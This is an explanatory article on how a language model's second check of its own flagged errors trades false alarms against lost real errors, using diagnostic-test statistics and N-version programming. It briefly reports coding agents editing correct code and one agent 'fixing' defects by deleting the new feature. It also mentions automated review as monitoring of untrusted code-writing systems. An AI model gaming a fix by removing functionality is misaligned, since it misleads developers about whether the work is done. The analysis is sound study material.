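# When a language model's second check of its own flagged errors removes false alarms, and when it loses real errors

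## What a second check does to a list of flagged errors

People use language models to look for mistakes in computer code, documents, mathematical proofs and the output of other models. The model returns a list of flags, each claiming that a particular item contains an error. In *CIVER*, Song, Haque and colleagues (2026) treat a code-review comment as true if the defect it describes exists in the code and false if it does not, however plausible the comment sounds. Many flags are false. A common remedy is a second check, often by the same model, that covers only the flagged items and keeps or drops each flag. Doctors have long followed a diagnostic test with a confirmatory one in the same way, and most of the statistics carry over.

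False flags waste time even when nobody believes them. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, permanently closed their bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for security reports) after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. False flags can do more harm when they go to a program that repairs whatever it is told to. Song and colleagues warn that a false flag may lead a coding agent to change code that worked.

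### From first pass to action

*BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer at ByteDance that checks its own comments. RuleChecker, a language model with extra training on 219 review rules, first writes comments on a proposed code change. ReviewFilter, a second model built from the same base model, then marks each comment to be kept or dropped. The system merges near-duplicates and shows the remaining comments to the developer, who decides what to change.

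In one example, a function that computes the area of a circle takes an input called `radius`, but the formula uses `radious`. RuleChecker correctly flags the misspelling. In another case, it incorrectly flagged the variable name `basicInfoInstantHome`, with an instruction to the developer to remove an underscore that the name doesn't contain. ReviewFilter's only purpose is to catch false flags like this one. The company added it after further training of RuleChecker failed to eliminate such invented errors.

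Other companies have built similar systems. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's version, which has an "issue collector" and an "issue validator" that scores each issue from 0 to 10. The system then discards some issues using a score threshold and hand-written rules. Anthropic's *Code Review* runs several agents at once, each looking for a different class of problem, and then tests the candidates against how the code behaves. Developers normally act on the results themselves, though a version that runs on their own machines has an option to apply the fixes automatically. OpenAI has an automated reviewer read every code change proposed inside the company, and presents this as a safety measure for checking the work of code-writing systems that nobody can assume are trustworthy.

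### Counting true flags, false flags and missed errors

Suppose a reviewer like ByteDance's checks 1,000 functions, 10 of which contain an error. Suppose it flags 90% of the functions with an error and 10% of those without one. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Function has an error | Function has no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 true flags | 99 false flags | 108 |
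| Not flagged | 1 missed error | 891 rightly left alone | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags. Here it is 9 of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of error-free items that the reviewer does not flag, which is 891 of 990, also 90%. Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are true. It is 9 of 108, or about 8%, so the developer gets eleven false flags for every true one.

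Nothing has gone wrong with the reviewer. It is simply that 990 functions had a chance to produce a false flag and only 10 had a chance to produce a true one. The share of items that contain an error is the prevalence, 1% in this case, and precision depends on it:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

which gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083.

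People often mistake recall for precision. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. About 86% of patients with the cancer test positive, which is the test's recall. A patient with a positive result wants to know the precision, which is the share of people with positive results who have the cancer. The 86% figure alone doesn't show that this share is high.

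Higher specificity reduces false positives, but they can still outnumber true positives when the condition being tested for is rare. In *One or two serological assay testing strategy*, a model of hepatitis testing with 99% specificity produced as many false positives as true positives at a prevalence of 1%, and more than ten times as many below 0.1%.

The same effect can make a reviewer look much better in a test than in use, so a precision figure means little without the prevalence of errors in the material tested. ByteDance's test set had 1,397 cases, and 767 of them, about 55%, contained a violation. At that prevalence, the invented reviewer above, with 90% recall and 90% specificity, would have a precision of about 92%, compared with 8% on the 1,000 functions.

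### What the second check can and cannot change

In the table, one function has an error that the first pass missed. The second check covers only the 108 flagged functions, so it cannot recover that error. It can remove some of the nine true flags but cannot add a tenth, so recall stays the same or falls. This holds for any filter. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested language models as filters on the warnings of static analysers (older tools that inspect code without running it). The best method judged warnings with 93–94% accuracy, but the pipeline was still limited to bugs that the analysers could detect.

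A second check raises precision only if it keeps a larger share of the true flags than of the false ones. For example, a check that removed every third flag regardless of content would leave 6 true flags and 66 false ones. Precision would still be 8%, but recall would drop from 90% to 60%. A check that removed a larger share of the true flags than of the false ones would lower both precision and recall.

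ByteDance's figures show a filter that does discriminate. The percentages that Sun and colleagues published work out to these counts on the 767 violations:

| | True flags | False flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleChecker alone | 349 | 263 | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| After ReviewFilter | 305 | 160 | 65.6% | 39.8% |

ReviewFilter kept 87% of the true flags and 61% of the false ones. These two shares, the keep rates, determine nearly everything else about a second check. ReviewFilter removed 103 false flags but also lost 44 real errors, in addition to the 418 that RuleChecker had already missed. These numbers may not be exact, because a language model, not a person, judged whether each comment matched the known violation, and the paper's text gives slightly different precision figures for the comparison, 54.5% and 67.1%. It is still clear enough that the second check raised precision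 and lowered recall.

In the same experiment, a filter stage did almost nothing with ByteDance's general-purpose model, which had no special training for code review. Precision rose from 7.65% to 7.70% and recall stayed at 13.56%, because the filter kept practically every flag, true or false.

### The medical counterpart

Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, set out two simple rules for combining two tests. Under the AND rule, also known as "believe the negative", a patient counts as positive only if both tests are positive, so anyone who was negative on the first test doesn't need the second. A second check of flagged errors works the same way, because it looks only at what the first check flagged. Under the OR rule, or "believe the positive", one positive result is enough, so the second test goes to the people who were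 negative on the first.

Clinics use the AND rule to confirm HIV and hepatitis infections. Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) simulated both rules for Covid-19 in *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*. They assumed a population of 100,000 people, 20,000 of them infected, a rapid test with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and a laboratory test with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

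| | Infected people found | Healthy people called infected |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid test alone | 14,000 | 2,400 |
| Both tests positive (AND) | 12,600 | 48 |
| Either test positive (OR) | 19,400 | 3,952 |

The AND rule nearly eliminates false positives but misses 1,400 more infections. The OR rule finds most of the infections the rapid test missed but adds about 1,500 false positives. The figure of 48 is optimistic because the simulation assumes that the two tests err independently, and a language model that checks its own flags may well repeat its mistakes. Fanshawe and colleagues also note that the AND rule usually raises precision but is not guaranteed to. The gain can disappear if the tests tend to agree more on healthy people than on sick ones.

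In medicine, the rapid test's result does not influence the laboratory test, which analyses a sample. But a language model that checks a flag normally reads the flag, often with the argument for it, so it starts from a claim that there is an error.

Code review also uses the OR rule when several reviewers' flags all go into one list. Anthropic's parallel agents do roughly this before the verification step applies an AND rule to the pooled list. Higher recall has to come from the pooling stage or from another pass over the unflagged code.

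### Two meanings of "false positive"

The literature on second checks uses "false positive" in two opposite ways. When the task is finding errors, a "positive" is a reported error, so in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) a false positive is a complaint about something that was not a defect. Studies of answer checking use "positive" to mean an accepted answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define the false positive rate as the rate at which a checker accepts wrong solutions, as do Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of automatic checkers used in training.

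The clash in terms is worst in code review, where both conventions are in use. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether a piece of code met its written requirement, and counted yes as the positive answer. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Jin and Chen call these rejections false negatives, but they would be false positives in a study that counts a flagged error as the positive result.

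After the first pass judges the code, the second check judges the resulting flags. Each flag is itself an answer, "this is an error", so "accepting a wrong answer" here means keeping a false flag.

| What happens | Error hunter's term | Answer checker's term |
|---|---|---|
| First pass flags correct code | False positive | False negative |
| First pass leaves faulty code unflagged | False negative | False positive |
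| Second check keeps a false flag | False positive | False positive |
| Second check drops a true flag | False negative | False negative |

With that translation, we can apply results on answer-checking to flagged errors. Lu and colleagues measure a checker by its "verifier gain", the precision of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of the model that wrote them. For flags, this is precision after the second check minus precision before it, which is 8.6 percentage points for ReviewFilter. But a wrong rejection does less harm in their setting, because the model tries the problem again. When a second check wrongly drops a flag, nothing replaces it, and the error stays in the code.

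### Filtering is not self-correction

Many papers on whether models can catch their own mistakes study self-correction, which is a different task from filtering a list of flagged errors. In self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its answer, in some versions writes a critique, and then produces a revised answer. The revision can correct a wrong answer, which a filter cannot do, but it can also spoil a right one. In Zhang's (2026) *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, the small model Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers to 1,319 school-level maths problems, correcting 381 wrong answers and spoiling 44 of the 230 that had been right.

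A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected their mistakes on general tasks using only their own prompted feedback. Two years later, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues measured gains from self-correction on some tasks in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 76% to 94% on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to verify.

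Neither result directly measures how well a model filters flags. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates three abilities: noticing an error, locating it, and fixing it. A second check requires less, because the flag already names a place and a problem, and the model only has to judge whether the problem is real. So a model that is bad at fixing its answers might still filter flags reasonably well.

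An agent asked to review and repair code in a single step can end up editing code that is correct. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) gave coding agents a set of proposed code changes, five of which had no defect. Agents working alone usually edited those five. When they were told instead to fix the findings of an external checker, which found nothing wrong with the five, they left the code unchanged. Wynter's company sells the checker. On the changes that did have defects, the largest model working alone eliminated the problem by removing the new feature in 44 of 125 runs. A filter can't do that kind of damage itself, because it only removes flags and doesn't edit the code.

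## Calculating what a second check will remove, lose and be worth

The two keep rates are enough to predict what a second check will do to a list of flags. In the formulas below, r1 is the keep rate for true flags and r0 is the keep rate for false flags. For ByteDance's ReviewFilter, r1 was 0.87 and r0 was 0.61.

### The odds rule

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds that a flag is true are the number of true flags divided by the number of false ones, and precision is the odds divided by one plus the odds. If the first pass returns T true flags and F false ones, the second check leaves r1 × T true flags and r0 × F false ones, so the odds change by a single factor:

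odds after = odds before × r1 / r0

Recall depends on r1 alone, because r1 is the chance that a real error stays on the list once the first pass has flagged it:

final recall = first-pass recall × r1

ByteDance's figures fit both rules. The odds began at 349/263, or 1.33. Multiplying them by an r1/r0 of 1.44 gives 1.91, which corresponds to ReviewFilter's final precision of 65.6%.

When most flags are false, the second check must be very selective to reach high precision. If a reviewer starts with 9 true flags and 99 false ones, the odds that a flag is true are 1 to 11, so the check needs an r1/r0 of 11 to reach a precision of 50%, and of 99 to reach 90%. Even a check that lost no true flags would have to remove 98 of the 99 false ones to reach 90%.

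The first pass follows the same rule. Its flag multiplies the odds that an item contains an error by Se1/(1 − Sp1), where Se1 is the first pass's recall (sensitivity) and Sp1 is its specificity. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that look for made-up references in papers, and assumed that about 2% of references are made up. At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of only about 16%, so its flag multiplied the odds by about nine. The most aggressive checkers found at least 87% of the made-up references, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags was true. Changing the assumed rate between 1% and 5% hardly affected the ranking of the models by precision. This follows from the odds rule, because the assumed rate gives every model the same starting odds.

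### When the two passes agree more than chance predicts

A checker's published accuracy normally comes from a test on all kinds of items, but a second check only covers items that the first pass flagged. Let Se2 be the share of all real errors that the checker would call errors if it checked every item, and let Sp2 be the share of all error-free items that it would accept. If the two passes' mistakes are independent, r1 equals Se2 and r0 equals 1 − Sp2. The mistakes are often not independent, because code that misleads the first pass can also mislead the second.

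Statisticians call this conditional dependence: the two tests agree more or less often than chance predicts, even among items with the same true status. One way to measure it is with two covariances. Among real errors, the covariance is the share that both passes call errors, minus the share that chance predicts, Se1 × Se2. Among error-free items, it is again the share that both passes call errors, minus (1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2). To get the keep rates, add each covariance back to its chance share and divide by the share of items that the first pass flags:

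r1 = Se2 + cov(real errors) / Se1

r0 = (1 − Sp2) + cov(non-errors) / (1 − Sp1)

*Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) credits the covariance form to a 1985 paper by Vacek. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* (Mathevon, Foucras and colleagues, 2017) used it to combine blood and faecal tests for a gut infection in 1,197 sheep. A model that treated the two blood tests as independent fitted the data much worse than one that included the covariances.

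The covariance among real errors helps the second check keep true flags, while the covariance among non-errors makes it keep false ones. This is because the checker tends to recognise the same errors as the first pass, but also tends to wrongly flag the same correct code. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) describes the effect among non-errors as a loss of specificity when a positive diagnosis requires two positive tests.

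The effect on false flags is usually much larger. The first pass flags most real errors but few error-free items, so Se1 is a large number and 1 − Sp1 a small one, and dividing by a small number magnifies the covariance. This is easier to see with correlations, which run from 0 for independence to 1 for perfect agreement (negative values mean that the tests disagree more than chance predicts). *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods* gives the conversion, which for non-errors is

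correlation = cov(non-errors) / √(Sp1 × (1 − Sp1) × Sp2 × (1 − Sp2))

and for real errors is the same with Se in place of Sp. If both passes have the same specificity, Sp, the formula for r0 shortens to 1 − Sp × (1 − correlation). So r0 can never fall below the correlation, however high the specificity. At a correlation of 0.5, two passes with 99.9% specificity would still agree on half of the first one's false flags.

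A calculation that assumes two tests err independently can greatly underestimate the false positives that remain, even when the correlation between their errors is modest. In the Covid-19 simulation by Pokharel and colleagues, the laboratory test reduced 2,400 false positives to 48. If the two tests' results had a correlation of 0.3 among healthy people, about 620 would remain.

The accuracy of the two passes limits how large each covariance can be:

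| | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| cov(real errors) | −(1 − Se1) × (1 − Se2) | smaller of Se1 and Se2, minus Se1 × Se2 |
| cov(non-errors) | −(1 − Sp1) × (1 − Sp2) | smaller of Sp1 and Sp2, minus Sp1 × Sp2 |

The lowest values apply when the two sensitivities, or the two specificities, add up to at least 1. At the lowest value for real errors, no error is missed by both passes. At the lowest value for non-errors, the passes share no false alarms, so the second check removes every false flag. At the highest value for non-errors, every false alarm from the more specific pass is also a false alarm from the other. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the same limits as bounds on combined sensitivity and specificity, and note that the two tests' separate accuracy figures are not enough to narrow them.

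### A cancer test taken twice

A medical example shows how large these effects can be in real data. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed results from patients in Oxford who twice took the same faecal test for hidden blood. The test helps doctors decide which patients with symptoms need a colonoscopy to look for bowel cancer.

| First test | Second test | People with cancer | People without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
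| Positive | Positive | 8 | 63 |
| Positive | Negative | 1 | 66 |
| Negative | Positive | 0 | 48 |
| Negative | Negative | 1 | 1,122 |

The first test flagged 9 of the 10 people with cancer and 129 of the 1,299 without it, a precision of 6.5%. Fanshawe and colleagues favoured the OR rule here because a missed cancer is so serious, but we can calculate the effect of the AND rule from their counts. If doctors required a second positive result, 8 people with cancer and 63 without it would still be flagged, and precision would rise to 11%.

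If the two tests had been independent, it would have risen to about 40%. The second test was positive for 111 of the 1,299 people without cancer, or 8.5%. At that rate it would have kept only 11 of the first test's 129 false positives, but it kept 63, or 49%. The formula gives the same result. The covariance among people without cancer is 0.040, so r0 = 0.085 + 0.040/0.099 = 0.49.

The correlation was higher among people with cancer (0.67) than among those without it (0.48). But it preserved less than one extra true positive in the cancer group, where 8 remained instead of the 7.2 expected under independence. In the group without cancer, it preserved 52 extra false positives.

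Ten cancers are far too few to estimate r1 precisely. When Fanshawe and colleagues allowed for cancers that the hospital records might have missed, the plausible range for the correlation among people with cancer was 0.07 to 0.93. For people without cancer, it was much narrower, from 0.40 to 0.56. The large overlap in false positives is therefore much better established than the loss of one cancer in nine. Also, only some patients had a repeat test, and they may not be typical of everyone who takes the first one.

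This kind of overlap is easy to miss if you check only how often both tests are negative. Both Oxford tests were positive for 4.8% of the people without cancer, about six times the 0.8% that independence predicts. But both were negative for 86%, which is close to the predicted 82%. Böttcher and colleagues compared pairs of Covid-19 antibody tests and found that both were negative in uninfected people about as often as independence predicts. Those pairs could still overlap heavily in their few false positives.

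Chiecchio, Malvano and colleagues (1994), in *Performance Assessment of Coupled Tests*, ran into this problem with two blood measurements of a thyroid hormone. They considered a population with 81 healthy people for every person with an underactive thyroid. Requiring two positive results would give a precision of 73.5% if the tests were independent, but the measured results gave 35.1%. The correlation between the two measurements in healthy people was only 0.28, and a model that included it still predicted 51%. Chiecchio and colleagues think the model's prediction was too high because only people with extreme readings test positive, and an average over all healthy people describes those readings badly. For the same reason, the overall agreement between two code reviewers is a poor guide to r0, which has to be measured on the false flags themselves.

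### The same calculation for a code reviewer

Suppose a model reviews 1,000 functions, 50 of which contain an error. It flags 40 of the 50 errors and 95 of the 950 error-free functions, so Se1 is 0.8 and Sp1 is 0.9. A second checker has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on functions in general. The table compares the flags it would leave if the two passes were independent with those it would leave if they had a correlation of 0.3 on real errors and 0.5 on error-free functions. The last row shows a different, worse checker. All the numbers are invented, and the fractions are averages over many such reviews.

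| | r1 | r0 | True flags left | False flags left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | | | 40 | 95 | 30% | 80% |
| Independent check | 0.90 | 0.10 | 36 | 9.5 | 79% | 72% |
| Correlated check | 0.945 | 0.55 | 37.8 | 52.3 | 42% | 76% |
| Harmful check | 0.60 | 0.70 | 24 | 66.5 | 27% | 48% |

The correlated check loses 2.2 real errors, compared with 4 for the independent check, but it leaves more than five times as many false flags. A team that knew only the checker's 90% accuracy figures would expect four in five flags to be true, but most would be false.

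The correlations in this example are not extreme. Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, simulated "moderate" dependence by setting each covariance halfway between zero and its upper limit. For this reviewer and checker, the halfway points are 0.040 for real errors and 0.045 for non-errors, and the table uses covariances of 0.036 and 0.045. Ling and colleagues found that such dependence reduced what a second test added to the first.

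Depending on the covariances, the same accuracy figures allow any r1 from 0.875 to 1 and any r0 from 0 to 1. A checker with those figures could therefore leave between 35 and 40 true flags, and between none and all of the 95 false ones.

In the last row, precision falls from 30% to 27% because the check keeps a larger share of the false flags than of the true ones. This can happen even with a checker that separates good code from bad fairly well, if most of the false alarms it raises are already on the list. Suppose that, over all functions, the checker reports an error in 60% of those that have one and only 10% of those that don't. If its verdicts on real errors are independent of the first pass, r1 is 0.6. If its verdicts on error-free functions have a correlation of about 0.67 with the first pass, r0 is 0.7.

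### When the check pays for itself

Higher precision doesn't prove that a check is worth having. A check that left 4 true flags and 1 false one would have a precision of 80%, but it would have removed 36 of the 40 real errors the reviewer found. The "verifier gain" of Lu and colleagues has the same weakness when people apply it to flags, because it measures only the change in precision.

To judge a check on flags, someone has to compare the harm from a false flag with the harm from a missed error. The check pays if

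(cost of a false flag) × F × (1 − r0) > (cost of a missed error) × T × (1 − r1) + (cost of one check) × (T + F)

The left side is the value of removing false flags. The right side is the harm from losing true flags plus the cost of running the check on every flag.

In the correlated example, the check removes about 43 false flags and loses 2.2 true ones. If running it is practically no burden, it is worthwhile as long as a missed error is less than about 19 times as bad as a false flag. That threshold falls to about 13 if running each of the 135 checks is a tenth as bad as a false flag. If running each one is a third as bad, the check isn't worthwhile even if missed errors are harmless.

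Doctors face the same choice between unnecessary procedures and missed disease. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* compares it to currency exchange, where the exchange rate is the number of false positives that are worth one true positive. People who cannot name such a rate can often say how likely a problem must be before they would act. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below, treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds against cancer at his threshold are 80 to 20. A threshold of 5% gives a ratio of 19, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out. So a developer who thinks a flag is worth investigating at a 5% chance of a real error, but not below, should be almost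 indifferent to the correlated check.

Dividing the false flags by the exchange rate and subtracting the result from the true flags gives the net benefit, measured in errors found. This table ignores the cost of running the check:

| | Missed error costs 4 false flags | 19 false flags | 99 false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 16.3 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Independent check | 33.6 | 35.5 | 35.9 |
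| Correlated check | 24.7 | 35.1 | 37.3 |
| Harmful check | 7.4 | 20.5 | 23.3 |

When a missed error is as bad as 4 false flags, both of the 90%-accurate checks are clearly worthwhile, but the correlated check gains only about half as much as the independent one. When a missed error is as bad as 99 false flags, which might be right for a serious security flaw, it is best to leave the list unchanged. The independent check is then worse than the correlated one because it discards more real errors.

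The break-even point alone does not show how large the gain is. It is nearly the same for the independent check (about 21 false flags) and the correlated one (about 19), because dependence roughly halves both the false flags removed and the true flags lost.

The useful range also has a lower limit. If a missed error is less than 1.4 times as bad as a false flag, even the shortened list in the correlated example, with 52 false flags and 38 true ones, takes more effort than it is worth. The harmful check has no useful range, because it beats skipping the second check only when a missed error is less than 1.8 times as bad as a false flag, and the team would then do better to throw away the whole list. Any other check that lowers precision also has no useful range.

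Real checks differ widely in how many false flags they remove for each true one they lose. ReviewFilter removed 103 false flags and lost 44 true ones, so it was worth using only if a missed violation did less harm than about 2.3 false flags. *MEvince* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to identify attack techniques in reports about malware. The system first accepted a claim that the Medusa malware sent out stolen data over an alternative network protocol, although the cited passage named no protocol. A verification step removed that claim and cut the number of false claims by 25 overall, but it also lost three true ones. Average precision rose from 36.6% to 38.4%, and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.306 to 0.310. Despite the small rise in F1, the step is worth having only if a missed technique does an analyst less harm than about eight false ones.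 For the Oxford patients, the second test would spare 66 people without cancer a referral and miss one person with cancer, though with so few cancers the true ratio could be very different.

These ratios also depend on the mix of true and false flags that goes into the check. If checking is free, the break-even point is F/T × (1 − r0)/(1 − r1), so it rises with the number of false flags per true one. ByteDance's test set had an unusually high share of violations, and RuleChecker produced fewer false flags than true ones on it. If RuleChecker produced five false flags for every true one in daily use, and ReviewFilter's keep rates stayed the same, the break-even point would rise from 2.3 to about 15.

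A team can also choose how much effort to put into each check. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of AI-driven discovery, models a checker whose false-positive rate falls steadily as it uses more computing power. In that model, using more computing power per candidate is worthwhile when invalid candidates are common or new valid ones are rare. A reviewer that raises eleven false flags for every true one meets the first condition. The model also assumes that enough computing power can make the false-positive rate arbitrarily low, but r0 may stop falling well before that if the extra effort goes into a checker that shares the first pass's misunderstandings.

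Sometimes nobody can estimate how much harm a missed error would do. For scientific problems where valid solutions are rare, *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) suggests a different target, which is to limit the share of valid solutions that the checker rejects and then reject as many invalid ones as possible. For flags, this means setting a minimum for r1 and then making r0 as small as possible. If the limit on lost true flags were 5%, the correlated check would narrowly fail because it loses 5.5%.

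### A stricter first pass

A stricter first pass can also shorten the list by reporting only the errors it is most confident about. Like a second check, this removes false flags but loses some true ones. A fair test compares a second check with a stricter first pass that finds the same number of real errors.

To put numbers on this, suppose the invented reviewer gives every function a suspicion score and flags those above a cutoff. Suppose also that the scores of faulty and error-free functions follow two bell curves of equal width. Raising the cutoff until the reviewer finds as many errors as each second check leaves gives these results:

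| | True flags left | False flags with the second check | False flags with a stricter first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 9.5 | 59 |
| Correlated check | 37.8 | 52 | 73 |
| Harmful check | 24 | 66.5 | 14 |

Even the correlated check does better than a higher cutoff, though by much less than it would if the two checks were independent. The advantage would disappear if the correlation on non-errors rose from 0.5 to about 0.74. The harmful check is far worse than a higher cutoff, which would leave about a fifth as many false flags. Böttcher and colleagues call a test efficient if no alternative does better on sensitivity or specificity without doing worse on the other, and the harmful check is far from efficient by that definition.

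*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* notes that moving the checker's cutoff changes the trade-off between losing valid candidates and removing invalid ones, but doesn't make the checker any better at telling them apart. A second check can improve on the first pass's trade-off only if it draws on information that the first pass lacked or didn't use.

In practice, a language model may not provide a useful score. It often returns only a verdict after a long chain of reasoning or a series of tool calls. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* reports an experiment that sampled 64 verdicts for each candidate solution to Putnam competition problems and counted the rejections. Repeated sampling can also supply a score for a first pass, but it may take more compute than a second check that runs once on each flag.

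### Ranking flags instead of deleting them

The second check could also sort the list instead of deleting from it. In the correlated example, the developer would first see the 90 flags that the checker confirmed, 42% of which are real errors. The 45 flags that it rejected would come after them and contain 2.2 real errors, or about one in 20.

A developer who stops after the first group gets the same result as if the check had deleted the rest. Reading the rest means going through about 43 false flags to find 2.2 more errors, the same 19 to 1 ratio as before. A ranked list lets the developer decide how far to read for each piece of code, whereas deletion applies one decision to every flag in advance. The developer can stop early on a minor display feature and read to the end on code that handles passwords.

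Ranking also lets a team treat different kinds of error differently. If finding a misleading variable name is worth putting up with 2 false flags and finding a security hole is worth putting up with 100, a single rule for deleting flags will be wrong for at least one of them. A team could delete rejected flags about names and keep rejected flags about security at the bottom of the list. A checker that gives scores, like Meta's 0-to-10 validator, can sort flags more finely than one that only answers yes or no.

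Ranking flags by the second check's verdict helps only if the check keeps a larger share of true flags than of false ones. The harmful check would put 24 true and 66.5 false flags at the top, and 16 true and 28.5 false ones at the bottom. Precision would be 27% in the top group and 36% in the bottom group, so a developer with limited time would start with the less precise group. But the 16 real errors at the bottom would still be on the list, and anyone who read a sample of the rejected flags could discover the problem.

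The benefit of ranking depends on someone reading the lower part of the list. If developers read only the first few flags, ranking loses almost as many real errors as deletion does. A coding agent that tries to fix every flag gains nothing from the order, so it still needs a cutoff.

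## Why the same model repeats its own mistakes

A model that checks its own flags may keep a false one for two reasons. The code may be confusing enough to mislead almost any reviewer, or the model may have a weakness of its own that affects both passes. Switching to a different model for the second check helps only when the weakness is specific to the first model.

### Some items are harder than others

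Suppose a model reviews the same error-free function many times, each time in a fresh session. It will wrongly flag some functions almost every time and others almost never. Let θ be the chance that a single pass wrongly flags a particular function. If neither of two passes sees the other's result, both flag that function with probability θ². Averaged over all error-free functions, the chance that both are wrong is

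E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E[θ] is the average of θ and Var(θ) is its variance, which measures how much θ differs from one function to the next. If every function were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the two passes would err independently. Any variation in difficulty makes them agree on more false flags than chance predicts, although neither pass influences the other. For repeated passes by one model, Var(θ) is the covariance among non-errors that raises r0. Eckhardt and Lee worked out this model in 1985 for separately written programs that fail on the same input.

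Suppose θ is 0.7 for 10% of error-free functions and 0.033 for the rest. The average is 0.1, so one pass wrongly flags 10% of error-free functions. E[θ²] is 0.05, so half of those false flags survive a second pass, five times as many as if the passes were independent. About 69% of the remaining false flags survive a third pass.

The second pass removes a larger share of the false flags than the third because it clears out the random slips. Among 950 error-free functions, the first pass raises about 28 false flags on easy functions and 67 on hard ones. The second pass leaves only about one of the 28 but 47 of the 67. After that, nearly every remaining false flag is on a hard function, and each further pass removes only 30% of them.

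Some real errors are also harder to catch than others. Suppose there are 50, and a single pass has a 95% chance of catching each of 35 and a 45% chance of catching each of the other 15. The table shows how many flags remain if each must survive every pass. These numbers are invented, and the counts are averages over many reviews.

| Passes that must all agree | True flags left | False flags left | False flags left if passes erred independently | Precision | False flags removed per true flag lost in the latest pass |
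|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 30% | |
| 2 | 34.6 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 42% | 8.8 |
| 3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 0.95 | 49% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 29.1 | 22.8 | 0.1 | 56% | 4.3 |

Precision keeps rising, but each pass removes fewer false flags per real error lost than the one before. A team that considers a missed error six times as bad as a false flag should stop after two passes.

A majority vote over many passes would do even worse in this example. It would flag exactly the functions that the model flags more than half the time, including all 95 hard functions, so it would raise as many false flags as a single pass. It would also find only 35 real errors instead of 40, because it would always miss the 15 that the model catches 45% of the time.

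*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested such votes on individual steps of olympiad-level mathematical proofs. The checker was gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model, set to reason briefly. Voting over as many as 16 passes was hardly better than using one pass. Letting the model reason for longer within a single pass raised its score from about 60 to 71 out of 100, on a measure that combines accuracy on correct and incorrect steps. A plausible reason, based on the difficulty model, is that repeating a quick check only gives a better estimate of how often that check goes wrong on a step, whereas longer reasoning can change that rate.

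### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. Engineers hoped this would make software reliable, and they calculated the benefit by assuming that the versions would fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million more. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of these. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126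 such cases. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

More than one programmer made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot the 180. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. The two also suggested that compilers and testing catch individual slips more easily than common misunderstandings. If so, shared faults make up a larger proportion of the faults left after testing, just as the false flags left after a second pass are mostly on hard functions.

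Supporters of N-version programming criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the original experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Among 48 programs, two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Even programs written by different agents and in different programming languages failed on the same tests. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

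A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. A vote can correct an error only when most versions handle the input correctly. That was probably true for a typical hard input, because the students and the agents both produced very reliable programs.

### A model judges its own answers

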